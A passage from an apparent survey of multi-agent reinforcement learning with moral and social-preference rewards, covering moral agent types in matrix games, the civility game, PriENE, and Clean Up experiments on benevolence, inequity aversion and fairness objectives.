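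| Mixed | 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Tennant and colleagues judged each pair of agents by the three sums described earlier: the collective return, the equality score of each round added up over the run, and the lower reward of each round added up the same way. They calculated all three from the game rewards, regardless of which rewards the agents trained on.

The collective and equality sums total the utilitarian and equality rewards over a run, so they measure how well each reward produced the outcome it rewards. All three sums include the random moves from early training. Half of all moves in a run are random and half of those are defections, so even a pair that settled on cooperation immediately would total about 55,000, not 60,000.

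### The prisoner's dilemma, pair by pair

By the end of training, four of the moral types had learned to cooperate with every partner: the utilitarian, deontological, kindness and mixed agents.

| Pair | Result at the end of training |
|---|---|
| Selfish and selfish | Both defect in 100% of runs |
| Selfish and equality | Both defect in 100% of runs |
| Selfish and any of the four cooperative types | The selfish agent exploits its partner in 100% of runs |
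| Equality and equality | Both defect in 50% of runs |
| Equality and any of the four cooperative types | The equality agent exploits its partner in 15–20% of runs; otherwise both cooperate |
| Any two of the four cooperative types | Both cooperate in 100% of runs |

Replacing one of two selfish agents with one of the four cooperative types therefore raises the collective return but lowers the minimum individual return, and only the moral agent is worse off.

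The utilitarian agent is still maximizing its own reward when it cooperates with a defector, because it earns 5 for cooperating and only 4 for defecting in return. The kindness agent earns 5 for cooperating whatever its partner does. The deontological agent's behavior is harder to explain, because both moves earn it 0 once its partner has defected. It defected in half the runs against a scripted partner that always defected, but the selfish learner exploited it in every run. The reward formula doesn't explain this difference, which may come from how the agent breaks ties.

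With β = 0.5, half of the mixed agent's reward is for equality, but it still earns more for cooperating with a defector (0.7) than for defecting back (0.5). Defecting back earns more only if β is above 0.625. In the experiments, the agent defended itself against defectors only when β was above 0.8, where it behaved just like a pure equality agent. Slow learning probably explains the gap between the two thresholds.

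The selfish agent also defected in every run against a scripted tit-for-tat partner, unlike the learners of Sandholm and Crites. Constant defection was not its best policy against this partner, since at γ = 0.9 always cooperating would return 30 and always defecting only 22.

The results also depend on how much the agents explore. Tennant and colleagues repeated the same-type pairings with agents choosing at random in a constant 5% of moves. Selfish pairs then ended in mutual defection in only a third of runs, with one agent exploiting the other in the rest. Utilitarian pairs ended in each of the four possible outcomes about equally often, so both cooperated in only a quarter of runs. The agents got stuck on whatever they learned first, because all estimates start at zero and all payoffs in this game are positive, which makes the first action an agent tries look better than the one it has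 not tried. Deontological and kindness agents cooperated under both exploration schedules, because their rewards directly penalize defection or give it nothing.

### Why rewarding equality did not produce the most equality

The equality agent scored lower on the equality measure than the other four moral agents in all three games, although it was the only one trained on that measure alone.

The cause is the tie noted earlier: mutual defection earns the full equality reward, just as mutual cooperation does. The equality agent therefore does best to match its partner's move, whatever that is. If the partner cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 0.4 + 0.6p on average and defecting earns 1 − 0.6p. The advantage of cooperating is

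0.6 × (2p − 1)

which is zero when p = ½. Since every partner starts by moving at random, the equality agent at first has nothing to learn from. The kindness agent gains 5 by cooperating from the first round.

Two equality agents score equally well whether they both cooperate or both defect, and they ended in mutual defection half the time, as we would expect by chance. Their equality score falls only when their moves differ, which happens often before they settle. Two kindness agents match sooner because each learns to cooperate regardless of what the other does.

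Tennant and colleagues instead attribute this to the equality agent not having finished learning. In its last 20 moves against a utilitarian partner, which always cooperated, the equality agent was still always defecting in 9% of runs and alternating between the two moves in another 11%. Both patterns lower its own moral reward, which against a cooperator is 0.4 for defecting and 1 for cooperating. When they extended training to 50,000 rounds, the equality agent learned to cooperate in every run with utilitarian, deontological and kindness partners.

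Slow learning therefore explains why the equality agent exploited cooperative partners. It does not explain mutual defection between two equality agents, since both already earn the maximum and more training would give neither a reason to change its move. The tie probably also causes the slow learning, because the equality agent cannot tell which action is better until its partner's behaviour is clear.

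### Games with only greed or only fear

The other two games were the volunteer's dilemma, also called Chicken, and the stag hunt. Each payoff is 1 higher than the one given earlier. In the volunteer's dilemma, agents get 4 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect; if only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 2. In the stag hunt, they get 5 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect; if only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets 1.

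| Result at the end of training | Prisoner's dilemma | Volunteer's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two selfish agents both defect | 100% | At most 25% | 36% |
| A selfish agent and a cooperative type both cooperate | 0% | Over 40% | Over 55% |
| A selfish agent exploits a cooperative type | 100% | 56–57% | Up to 43% |
| Two equality agents both defect | 50% | 40% | 48% |

The four cooperative types again cooperated with each other in every run. The selfish agent was much less consistent than in the prisoner's dilemma, probably because neither action has an advantage early in training. Against a partner that moves at random, cooperating and defecting both earn an average reward of 3 in the volunteer's dilemma and the stag hunt. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting looks better from the start, so the selfish agent soon learns to defect.

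Some of the behaviour counted as exploitation in the table also lowers the exploiter's own reward. In the stag hunt, a selfish agent that defects against a cooperator gets 4 instead of the 5 it would get by cooperating, and its partner gets 1 instead of 5. The selfish agent always learned to cooperate with a scripted partner that always cooperated, so it could find the better reply when its partner's behaviour was steady from the beginning.

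Two equality agents do especially badly in the volunteer's dilemma. Mutual defection is the worst outcome for both, with a payoff of 1 each, and they reached it in 40% of runs, more often than two selfish agents did.

### How much weight on the other agent is enough

The selfish and utilitarian rewards are two points on one scale:

reward = own + w × other

The selfish agent has w = 0 and the utilitarian agent has w = 1. We compare cooperating with defecting against each possible move by the partner to find where cooperation becomes the better choice in the prisoner's dilemma.

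- If the partner cooperates, cooperating earns 3 + 3w and defecting earns 4 + w. Cooperating is better if 2w > 1.
- If the partner defects, cooperating earns 1 + 4w and defecting earns 2 + 2w. Cooperating is again better if 2w > 1.

An agent with w above ½ therefore does best to cooperate in every round, whatever its partner does. The threshold is the agent's gain from defecting (1) divided by the partner's loss (2).

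The threshold is also ½ in the other two games. In the volunteer's dilemma, which has no fear motive, a weight above ½ removes the greed motive, because cooperating against a cooperator earns 4 + 4w and defecting earns 5 + 2w. In the stag hunt, which has no greed motive, a weight above ½ removes the fear motive, because cooperating against a defector earns 1 + 4w and defecting earns 2 + 2w.

An agent whose weight w is above the threshold cooperates even with a partner that always defects, and raising w further does not protect it. To protect itself, it needs a policy that depends on the partner's behavior, such as tit-for-tat, or a reward that does, such as inequity aversion, which a later section covers. The threshold also depends on the units of reward. If we multiply the partner's payoffs by ten, the agent's defection lowers the partner's payoff by 20, and a weight above 0.05 is enough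 for the agent to cooperate.

### When the moral value is not in the payoffs

Weighting the partner's payoff helps only if moral behaviour benefits the partner enough. In *A Structural Solution to Sequential Moral Dilemmas*, Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2020) asked more generally when agents that maximise their own return will learn to follow a given moral value.

They describe a moral value as a set of norms, each with a penalty for breaking it, and a function that scores how praiseworthy each action is. A policy is ethically aligned if it never breaks a norm and earns as much praise as possible. A sequential moral dilemma is a Markov game in which all the agents could follow ethically aligned policies, but in at least one Nash equilibrium some agent does not.

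Their example is the public civility game. Two agents walk across a small grid to their destinations, and a piece of garbage lies somewhere on the grid. An agent that finds it in front of it can push it out of the way at once, even if it hits the other agent, or take longer and push it all the way to a wastebasket. Each agent receives 20 for arriving, loses 1 for each step before that and loses 3 if the garbage hits it. With γ = 0.7, the average returns are:

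| | Other civil | Other uncivil |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent civil** | 5.30, 5.30 | 4.37, 6.38 |
| **Agent uncivil** | 6.38, 4.37 | 5.45, 5.45 |

Being uncivil earns an agent 1.08 more whatever the other agent does, just as defecting always earns more in the prisoner's dilemma. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, both agents also earn more when both are uncivil than when both are civil, so the game is not a social dilemma. Mutual incivility gives the highest collective return and the highest minimum return, and both agents receive the same amount.

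Being civil lowers the agent's own return by 1.08 and raises the other agent's by only 0.93, so the agent would choose it only if w were above 1.16. A utilitarian agent, with w = 1, would still choose to be uncivil. The main benefit of civility is a clean street, which neither agent's return includes. The two agents' returns leave out the other people who use the street, just as the shops' returns leave out the customers who pay higher prices.

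Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues therefore added the moral value directly to the rewards. An agent loses 10 if it throws garbage at the other agent and gains 10 if it puts garbage in the wastebasket. They chose these amounts so that an agent's worst return from being civil exceeds its best return from being uncivil, which makes every Nash equilibrium of the new game ethically aligned. They trained Q-learners for 3,000 episodes, tested them for 1,000, and repeated this 300 times for each kind of reward.

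| Training reward | Average steps to destination | Episodes in which an agent was hurt | Garbage ends in wastebasket | Garbage ends in the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game reward only | 3.68 | 63% | 13% | 74% |
| Game reward and penalty | 4.05 | 0% | 45% | 10% |
| Game reward, penalty and praise | 4.08 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The penalty alone ended the violence, but the agents then pushed the garbage to the side of the street as often as they put it in the wastebasket. When they also earned a reward for using the wastebasket, they used it every time. Civil behaviour made their journeys about 11% longer.

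The amounts of 10 came from a check on one small game. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (2021), the same three researchers showed how to calculate a sufficient weight for a single agent in general. Instead of one reward, the agent has a list of separate ones, in this case its individual reward R₀, a normative reward R_N that is negative when it breaks a norm, and an evaluative reward R_E for praiseworthy acts. The designer wants a policy that satisfies the ethical objectives completely and, among all such policies, earns the most individual reward. An ordinary learner needs a single number, so the designer combines the rewards:

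R = R₀ + w_E (R_N + R_E)

Let V₀ be the agent's expected return from the individual reward, and V_E its expected return from the two ethical rewards together. An ethical policy e beats an unethical policy u if

w_E > [V₀(u) − V₀(e)] / [V_E(e) − V_E(u)]

Like the threshold for w, this is what the agent gives up divided by what the moral term gains. A finite problem has finitely many deterministic policies, so some finite weight is large enough to make an ethical policy score higher than every unethical one. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that such a weight always exists if at least one policy satisfies the ethical objectives.

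To find the weight w_E, the algorithm first computes every policy that is optimal for some positive weight, then selects those that satisfy the ethical objectives, and finally solves for a weight at which these policies outperform all the others. The designer can then train an ordinary Q-learner on the combined reward.

The guarantee covers optimal policies, which a learner may not reach. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) states that the agent behaves ethically once its policy is close enough to the optimum. The equality agent still made mistakes after 10,000 rounds, so getting that close can take a long time even with four states. The proof also takes the norms and the praise function as given, so if a designer specifies them badly, a large weight still makes the agent follow them. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025)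 instead keeps the rewards as a list, so trade-offs between ethical goals stay visible.

### Mixed populations that choose their partners

These experiments used at most two agents, whose estimates fit in a table. Later work used neural networks and larger groups, and some of it fine-tuned language models with moral rewards, as a later section describes.

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, studied populations of 16 agents that choose whom to play. There were nine types of agent: selfish, utilitarian, deontological, equality and kindness agents, and an antisocial opposite of each of the last four. For example, the anti-utilitarian agent earns more when the two players' total payoff is lower, and the aggressive agent earns 5 for every defection. Each population had eight agents of one type and one of each other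 type. In every episode, each agent saw the latest move of all the others, picked a partner and played one round of the prisoner's dilemma. Training lasted 30,000 episodes, and the researchers repeated it 20 times.

Each agent received 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. If only one agent defected, it received 4 and its partner received 0. Defecting therefore raises an agent's payoff by 1 and lowers its partner's by 3, which reduces the threshold for w to one third.

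Cooperation was highest, at about 70%, where utilitarian or kindness agents were the majority. It was about 60% where deontological agents were the majority. These agents cooperated almost all the time, but they learned to pick anti-utilitarian and aggressive partners, which then exploited them. A deontological agent loses 5 only for defecting against an agent that has just cooperated, so it runs no risk of a penalty if it always picks a defector. The deontological agents earned the lowest game reward of any type but scored well on their moral reward. This could not happen in the two-player experiments, because they had no choice of partner.

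The equality agents never became fully cooperative. Tennant and colleagues attribute this to mutual cooperation and mutual defection earning these agents the same reward, rather than to slow learning. The average equality score was highest in the population where equality agents were the majority, but it never rose above 0.7. A round in which one agent exploits the other has payoffs of 4 and 0 and an equality score of 0, so exploitation still occurred in at least three rounds out of ten.

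Unexpectedly, the selfish agent cooperated in nearly 40% of its rounds when equality agents were the majority, but in only about 10% by the second half of training when utilitarian agents were. Tennant and colleagues attribute this to the equality agents' own cooperation rate of about 40%. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a population of utilitarian agents cooperated more, yet the selfish agent cooperated less. An equality agent gets the most reward by matching its partner's move, and it sees the partner's latest move before it chooses. If it expects the same move again, it will answer defection with defection, much as tit-for-tat does. A utilitarian agent cooperates with a defector, so a selfish agent loses nothing by defecting against it.

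### Combining several principles

Woodgate and Ajmeri (2025), in *Combining Normative Ethics Principles to Learn Prosocial Behaviour*, tried giving each agent several moral principles at once. Their method, PriENE, adds a moral signal to the game reward instead of replacing it. After each action, the agent checks three measures of the whole group: the total, the minimum, and the summed distance of each agent's well-being from the average. Each measure gives a positive signal if it improved, a negative one if it got worse and none if it stayed the same. The agent then trains on

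r′ = r + F

where r is the game reward and F is the average of the three signals.

Woodgate and Ajmeri compared PriENE agents with agents that followed only one principle, in a berry-harvesting game. Each society contained only one type of agent. Each agent can collect berries of only one colour, and some colours are more plentiful than others. Agents can eat berries or throw them to each other, and an episode ends after 200 steps or when all the agents have died.

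| Society | Gini coefficient | Minimum | Total | Episode length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egoistic (game reward only) | 0.43 | 2.06 | 69.12 | 95.08 |
| Utilitarian | 0.48 | 1.96 | 77.14 | 100.55 |
| Maximin | 0.42 | 2.09 | 79.51 | 106.20 |
| Egalitarian | 0.38 | 3.23 | 65.82 | 94.83 |
| PriENE | 0.37 | 2.81 | 78.64 | 106.85 |

PriENE beat each single-principle society on that principle's measure. It had a higher total than the utilitarian society, a higher minimum than the maximin society and a lower Gini coefficient than the egalitarian society. But the egalitarian society had the highest minimum, and the maximin society had the highest total. The difference in Gini coefficients is only 0.01, and Woodgate and Ajmeri describe the results as preliminary.

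The maximin reward barely raised the minimum, from 2.06 in the egoistic society to 2.09. Most actions probably do not change the worst-off agent's position, so an agent that has only this reward rarely gets feedback. An agent that also tracks the total and the spread gets feedback more often. The utilitarian society showed the familiar trade-off between total and distribution. Its total was 12% higher than the egoistic society's, but its minimum was lower and its inequality greater.

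The maximin and PriENE societies seem to have had higher totals than the utilitarian one because their episodes lasted longer. Dividing each total by episode length gives the utilitarian society the highest rate, at 0.77 berries per step, compared with 0.75 for maximin and 0.74 for PriENE.

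## Clean Up: who does the unpaid work

In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating is a single move, and both players give up the same amount by making it. In many kinds of shared work, only some agents need to contribute, and the group has to work out which ones. Hughes and colleagues built this problem into Clean Up, a game that rewards agents for eating apples but not for cleaning the river that the apples depend on. The group's collective return can be high even when the agents that clean get almost no reward.

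### The game

Five agents move around a grid with an orchard on one side and a river on the other. Each apple is worth 1 to the agent that eats it. Waste keeps appearing in the river, and apples grow more slowly as it builds up. When waste covers 40% of the river, apples stop growing. Each episode starts just past that limit, so there are no apples to eat until an agent clears some of the waste.

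Agents remove waste by firing a cleaning beam, which earns them no reward. The beam has a short range, so a cleaner has to leave the orchard, and the others eat the apples that its work produces. Agents can also fine each other: the agent that fires the fine loses 1, and the agent it hits loses 50. In the version of the game that *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) describes, an agent also loses 1 each time it uses the cleaning beam, so a cleaner can end up with a negative return.

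### Why independent learners free-ride

To check that Clean Up is a social dilemma, Hughes and colleagues trained groups in which some agents could not clean and the rest received a small group reward to encourage cleaning. They plotted the average return of a cleaner and of a free-rider against the number of other agents that cleaned. This plot, called a Schelling diagram, serves as a payoff table for games with more than two players. It shows that an agent earns more by staying in the orchard as long as some of the others clean, but that no agent earns anything if nobody cleans.

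With two agents, the game looks much like Chicken, because an agent whose partner refuses to clean still does better to clean than to go without apples. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, all ten training runs with two selfish learners ended with one agent cleaning and the other free-riding. The average equality score across these runs was 0.34, which means the poorer agent got about a sixth of the pair's total reward.

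Cleaning is also hard to learn. Collecting an apple gives an immediate reward, but cleaning makes apples grow faster over many later steps, when the cleaner may be far from the orchard. To learn that cleaning is worthwhile, an agent would have to connect it with rewards that arrive late and depend on what four other agents do in the meantime.

When the number of cleaners falls, the other agents may be free-riding, or the group may be dividing the labour. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) distinguishes the two by the total waste a group clears. It reports on groups of five language-model agents over five trials of a Clean Up variant. Between the second trial and the fifth, groups using Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemma 4 31B kept clearing about as much waste, and their returns held steady or rose, which suggests specialisation. Groups using GPT-6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna, Qwen3.8-27B or DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cleared noticeably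 less, and their returns fell, which suggests free-riding.

### Three social preferences

One remedy is to add a social term F to each agent's game reward, as PriENE does. In this case the term depends on how well every agent has been doing lately, which each agent tracks with the fading score mentioned earlier, called a reward trace:

eᵢ(t) = γλ eᵢ(t − 1) + rᵢ(t)

Here λ, between 0 and 1, controls how fast old rewards fade. If γλ is 0.95, an apple adds 1 to the trace when the agent eats it, and 0.6 of that is left ten steps later.

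Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, compare three social terms:

- Benevolence: F = α × (average trace of the others)
- Social value orientation: F = α × (cos φ × own trace + sin φ × average trace of the others)
- Inequity aversion: F = −α × (average amount by which others are ahead) − β × (average amount by which the agent is ahead)

For inequity aversion, both averages include all the other agents, with zeros for those not ahead in the first and those not behind in the second. Social value orientation comes from social psychology, and its angle φ sets how much weight the agent gives to others' rewards relative to its own, from 0° (none) to 45° (equal weight).

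Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, use a different formula under the same name. They calculate the angle the agent has actually reached and penalise its distance from a target:

θ = arctan(average trace of the others / own trace)

F = −w × |target − θ|

With a target of 45°, the penalty is zero when the agent's trace equals the others' average, whether both are high or low. This version therefore works more like inequity aversion, whereas the other version adds up rewards.

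With inequity aversion, even a small β has a large effect, because the penalty applies at every step until the agent's lead fades. Suppose γλ is 0.95 and an agent is already ahead of everyone. One more apple raises its trace by 1, then by 0.95, then 0.9025, and so on, which adds up to 20. With β = 0.05, the penalties total 1 if we ignore discounting, which cancels the reward for the apple. With β = 0.1, eating the apple leaves the agent worse off.

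### Aversion to being ahead and to being behind

Hughes and colleagues took inequity aversion from behavioural economics, where it explains why people in laboratory games often share money they could keep. They loosely compared aversion to being ahead of others with guilt, and aversion to being behind them with envy. They tested each in Clean Up and Harvest, a version of the apple commons in which agents fine each other instead of imposing time-outs. Independent learners did badly in both games.

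In Clean Up, aversion to being ahead helped. When all five agents had it, two of them consistently cleaned large amounts of waste and the collective return was high. An agent with a lead can reduce its penalty by cleaning, because this gives the others more to eat. Aversion to being behind did not help. It gives a poor agent a reason to fine a rich one but does not make cleaning more attractive.

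In Harvest, the results were reversed. Aversion to being ahead helped only a little, but a single agent averse to being behind was enough to make a group of five harvest sustainably. When another agent pulls ahead by taking too many apples, the averse agent fines it at the moment it overharvests. The agents ate many more apples, but the fines cancelled a large part of the gain.

When the researchers delayed the penalty, the benefit disappeared in both games. This supports their view that inequity aversion works by giving an agent an immediate reason to avoid behaviour whose harm comes much later.

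Two smaller games show what each aversion does when there is no dilemma. In the first, an agent has all the apples and can press a button to send the uneaten ones to another agent. Agents averse to being ahead pressed it, although they could only lose by doing so. In the second, an agent with fewer apples can destroy the uneaten apples of a richer one. Agents averse to being behind destroyed them, although they gained nothing by it. The equality score allows the same levelling down.

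Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that agents averse to being ahead are easy to exploit. Cooperation in Clean Up required most of the group to have this aversion, so the aversion does not protect a few such agents among selfish ones.

### Judging others by one's own rewards

All these formulas require the other agents' rewards. A simulation can supply them, but a self-driving car, for example, cannot read the reward signal of a car from another manufacturer. Mohamed and colleagues tested whether agents could do without the others' rewards. During training, each agent received the observations and actions of all the others but only its own reward.

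Each agent trained a model to predict its own reward from what it observed, what it did and what it observed next. It then applied the model to the other agents' experience, in effect estimating what it would have earned in their place. These estimates should match the other agents' actual rewards if all agents receive the same reward for the same event, as they do when every apple is worth 1. If an agent only cleans, its model might stop recognizing when an apple is eaten, so each agent also stored its own rewarded moments and kept training the model on them.

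An agent can use the estimates to compute a social term that it adds to its reward, as before, or it can leave its reward unchanged and use the estimates when it updates its policy. The learners here have a critic, a network that predicts future return, and they make an action more likely if the outcome is better than the critic predicted. In the policy-update method, an agent also applies its critic to the other agents' experience, and makes its own action more likely if their outcomes were better than predicted.

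Some of the learners that used the estimates in the reward also had a "look-ahead". It adds to each agent's trace a share of the return that the observer's critic predicts from that agent's position:

standing of j = trace of j + [γ(1 − γ)/(1 − γλ)] × (critic's value of j's next observation)

In the main experiments, agents could see the whole map and trained for 5 million steps. With five agents, Mohamed and colleagues tried 108 combinations of method and settings on three random seeds. For each type of learner, they selected the settings with the best collective return and those with the best Nash welfare, subtracting a standard deviation to penalise unreliable results. They then trained the selected learners from scratch on eight new seeds, so that a lucky run during tuning could not inflate the results.

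### Who ate and who cleaned

This table gives averages over the held-out seeds for five agents, with settings selected by collective return. "Estimated" means that agents used their own reward models.

| Social preference | Others' rewards | Collective return | Nash welfare | Minimum return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not used | 248 | 37 | 5 |
| Benevolence | True | 1,530 | 70 | 0 |
| Benevolence | Estimated, in the reward | 1,512 | 85 | 0 |
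| Benevolence | Estimated, in the policy update | 1,286 | 214 | 83 |
| Social value orientation | True | 1,405 | 65 | 5 |
| Social value orientation | Estimated, in the policy update | 1,205 | 210 | 84 |
| Inequity aversion | True | 964 | 178 | 96 |
| Inequity aversion | Estimated, in the reward with look-ahead | 1,353 | 270 | 252 |

Benevolent agents with access to true rewards produced about 1,530 apples, but the two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning, and the poorest earned nothing. The richest ate a third of the apples and did almost no cleaning. The poorest agent's return levelled off early in training and never recovered. At the settings selected by Nash welfare, social value orientation with true rewards produced more, 1,710 apples, and its poorest agent also earned nothing.

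Even a Nash welfare of 70 overstates how well the benevolent group did. Mohamed and colleagues add 1 to each return before taking the geometric mean and subtract 1 afterwards. Without this adjustment, the group's Nash welfare would be zero.

The group with the most equal returns used inequity aversion with estimated rewards and the look-ahead. Its Nash welfare of 270 almost equalled its average return, which happens only when agents' returns are nearly the same. It produced about 12% fewer apples (1,353 ± 93, against 1,530 ± 289), but this difference is uncertain because the 95% intervals overlap. The intervals for Nash welfare are far apart. Cleaning was shared less equally than returns, and the two poorest agents did 51% of it, when an equal share would be 40%.

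Estimating rewards was not enough to make groups more equal. When benevolent agents used the estimates in their reward, they split into eaters and cleaners, as they did with true rewards. When they used the same estimates in the policy update instead, the poorest agent got 83 apples, although the two poorest agents still did 89% of the cleaning.

The cost of sharing also depends on the size of the group.

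| Agents | Learner | Collective return | Nash welfare | Minimum return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Benevolence, true rewards | 1,010 | 62 | 0 |
| 3 | Inequity aversion, true rewards | 820 | 265 | 216 |
| 7 | Benevolence, true rewards | 2,609 | 80 | 0 |
| 7 | Benevolence, estimated, in the policy update | 1,953 | 199 | 34 |
| 7 | Inequity aversion, estimated, in the reward | 1,069 | 151 | 116 |

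With three agents, inequity aversion with true rewards gave the highest Nash welfare, so estimated rewards were not always better. With seven agents, the group with the highest minimum return produced 59% fewer apples than the most productive group. The benevolent group with estimated rewards had the highest Nash welfare but not the highest minimum return. Its two poorest agents did 86% of the cleaning and got 5% of the apples.

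Agents can share the cleaning within an episode because it is needed throughout. They could not share the work this way in Escape Room, another of the games. In the five-agent version, at least three agents must pull a lever at once, each losing 1 reward, to open a door that gives 10 to every agent standing at it. The best possible total reward is 17, and in the groups that reached it, the same three agents pulled the lever every time.

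Mohamed and colleagues then gave each agent a ledger of everyone's estimated returns over past episodes, which made further gains worth less to an agent that had been ahead. In one group, the minimum return rose from −1 to 1.3, but the total fell from 17 to about 13 because agents decided independently whether to pull, so the number pulling was often wrong. The ledger brought no clear benefit in Clean Up. Explicit rotation of cleaning duty reappears later with coding agents.

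### Why true rewards can backfire

Among groups of five inequity-averse agents, the group with true rewards produced 964 apples and the group with estimates and the look-ahead produced 1,353. Mohamed and colleagues think the true rewards hindered the group. A trace records only past rewards, so an agent that has just cleaned the river looks poor, even though apples are about to grow. An agent that has just eaten looks rich and is penalized for being ahead. If the penalty is strong, the agent learns to stop eating just when the clean river has made food plentiful. With true rewards and a strong penalty, groups harvested nothing on any of the tuning seeds. The selected learner therefore had a weak penalty, which gave its agents less reason to share the work.

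This argument is about looking backwards, not about whether the rewards are true. In Clean Up, the estimated rewards were almost identical to the true ones, with a correlation of at least 0.98, but inequity-averse agents that used the estimates produced only about half as much without the look-ahead. The look-ahead raised output by crediting a cleaner with the apples it could expect to eat. Since the learner with true rewards had no look-ahead, the comparison does not show that agents do better when they cannot see each other's rewards.

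### Partial views, the commons and different tastes

The look-ahead hurt performance when agents could see only a 15 × 15 window around themselves. Inequity-averse agents with estimated rewards and the look-ahead earned nothing in Clean Up. The reward estimates remained accurate, but the critic had to estimate the value of another agent's position in an unfamiliar part of the map, so agents reacted to inequities that did not exist. Agents with true rewards harvested 573 apples without the look-ahead and none with it.

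Benevolence in the policy update held up much better under the partial view, with agents collecting about 1,280 apples. When these agents had a memory of past observations, they collected 1,725 and had the highest Nash welfare of any learner in that setting, 224. Benevolent agents with true rewards and memory collected 2,196, but the poorest again got nothing.

In the commons game, each group had seven agents.

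| Learner in the commons | Collective return | Nash welfare | Minimum return |
|---|---|---|---|
| No social preference | 211 | 30 | 28 |
| Benevolence, true rewards | 657 | 6 | 1 |
| Benevolence, estimated, in the policy update | 416 | 36 | 9 |
| Social value orientation, true rewards | 744 | 27 | 3 |
| Inequity aversion, true rewards | −1,935 | 0 | −771 |
| Own reward rescaled, others ignored | 302 | 42 | 31 |

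Agents learned some restraint from estimated rewards, but collected more apples with true rewards. Mohamed and colleagues attribute the difference partly to a weaker reward model, which worked from image features and was dominated by the 50-point penalty for being hit by a beam. The extra apples went to very few agents. In the benevolent group with true rewards, one agent took about 560 of the 657. Inequity-averse agents with true rewards fired at each other until the collective return was far below zero. By contrast, a single envious agent made its group sustainable in the earlier Harvest experiments, so the effect of punishment seems to depend heavily on how many agents punish and how strongly.

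Control agents that ignored one another and only had their own rewards rescaled achieved the highest Nash welfare and the highest minimum return in the commons. A fair distribution in this game is therefore not evidence that agents take each other's welfare into account.

Mohamed and colleagues also changed the rewards in Clean Up so that two of the five agents got 2 for each apple. An agent that got 1 then underestimated these agents' rewards, because it valued their apples as if they were its own. The poorest agent still did better in groups with estimated rewards than in groups with true rewards. Under inequity aversion, the minimum return was 224 with estimated rewards and 117 with true rewards. But no group adjusted for the difference in apple value. The agents that got 2 per apple ate about as many apples as the others, so their returns were about twice as high. They would have had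 to eat more of the apples to maximise the total return, or fewer to equalise returns.

### Combining altruism and fairness

In the experiments with five agents, benevolence alone tended to create a class of cleaners. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* tries to prevent this with the altruistic and fairness preference (AFP), the power mean described earlier. For two agents with positive returns, it reduces to

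u = (a × own^ρ + (1 − a) × other^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The weight a sets how selfish the agent is, and a lower ρ puts more weight on equality. AFP uses the returns that follow an action rather than traces of past rewards, so a cleaner does not count as poor just before the apples grow.

The Clean Up experiment used a = 0.3, which gives the other agent more weight than the agent itself. Suppose two agents can share 310 apples equally or split them 10 and 300. At ρ = 1, which is pure altruism, an agent values the equal split at 155 and the unequal split, with 10 for itself and 300 for its partner, at 213, so it prefers to clean and get fewer apples. At ρ = 0.2, the value used in the experiment, the equal split is still worth 155 but the sacrifice is worth only about 135, so the agent prefers to share equally.

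Pairs of agents trained for 50,000 episodes on ten seeds, in a version of Clean Up where the cleaning beam failed half the time. An agent counted as a cleaner if it used the beam at least 50 times per episode. The equality score is corrected for group size.

| Training target | Runs in which both clean | Collective return per step | Equality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 0 of 10 | 0.12 | 0.34 |
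| Average of both rewards | 0 of 10 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Inequity aversion | 2 of 10 | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| AFP | 9 of 10 | 0.31 | 0.77 |

Training both agents on their average reward raised the total by half, but the poorer agent's share fell to about 3%. Inequity aversion led to a more equal split of the apples, mainly because the free-rider left some for its partner, but the pair did not clean more. With AFP, both agents usually cleaned. When the cleaning beam always worked, both cleaned in only six runs out of ten, probably because one agent could then keep up with the waste.

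Lowering ρ made income and work more equal but did not noticeably change the total amount of cleaning. Lowering a increased the cleaning, but equality collapsed at extremely low values. In Harvest, AFP earned 0.72 per step, compared with 0.49 for selfish agents and 0.43 for inequity-averse ones, but these figures come from a single seed. AFP agents rarely punished free-riders, so the results for matched pairs may not carry over to mixed groups.

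Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov Games*, combine altruism and fairness by taking logarithms. Each agent maximises

ln V_own + α × (sum of ln V over the other agents)

where V is an agent's expected return. At α = 1, this is the logarithm of the product that defines Nash welfare, and every agent has the same target. Xu and colleagues derive the smallest α that makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium:

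α = ln(T/R) / ln(R/S)

For the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier (T = 4, R = 3, S = 1), this threshold is about 0.26. By the same calculation, defecting against a defector is better until α reaches 1. An agent with α between 0.26 and 1 therefore does best to match its partner's move. An agent that adds its partner's payoff without the logarithm, at a weight above ½, would cooperate with a defector, so the logarithm offers some protection from exploitation.

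In Clean Up with seven agents and short episodes of 100 steps, groups with α = 1 ate about 120 apples per episode. Groups trained on the plain sum of rewards ate about 40, and only two of their agents learned to harvest, so the Gini coefficient was near 0.8. Xu and colleagues explain that an agent trained on the sum is rewarded for every apple the others eat, whatever it does, so it learns little about its own actions. With logarithms, groups ate the most apples at α = 0.7, and at α = 1 they ate fewer apples and shared them less equally than at any lower value tested.

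The low total under the plain sum doesn't necessarily contradict the high output of the benevolent agents, because the two groups were trained differently. The benevolent agents kept their own reward at full weight and, in the groups of three and seven, put a weight of only 0.01 to 0.03 on the others' traces. They also trained for 5 million steps, compared with 300,000 for the agents given the plain sum. The experiment therefore shows that agents have trouble learning from the plain sum, not that the sum always leads to fewer apples.

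### When agents are not alike

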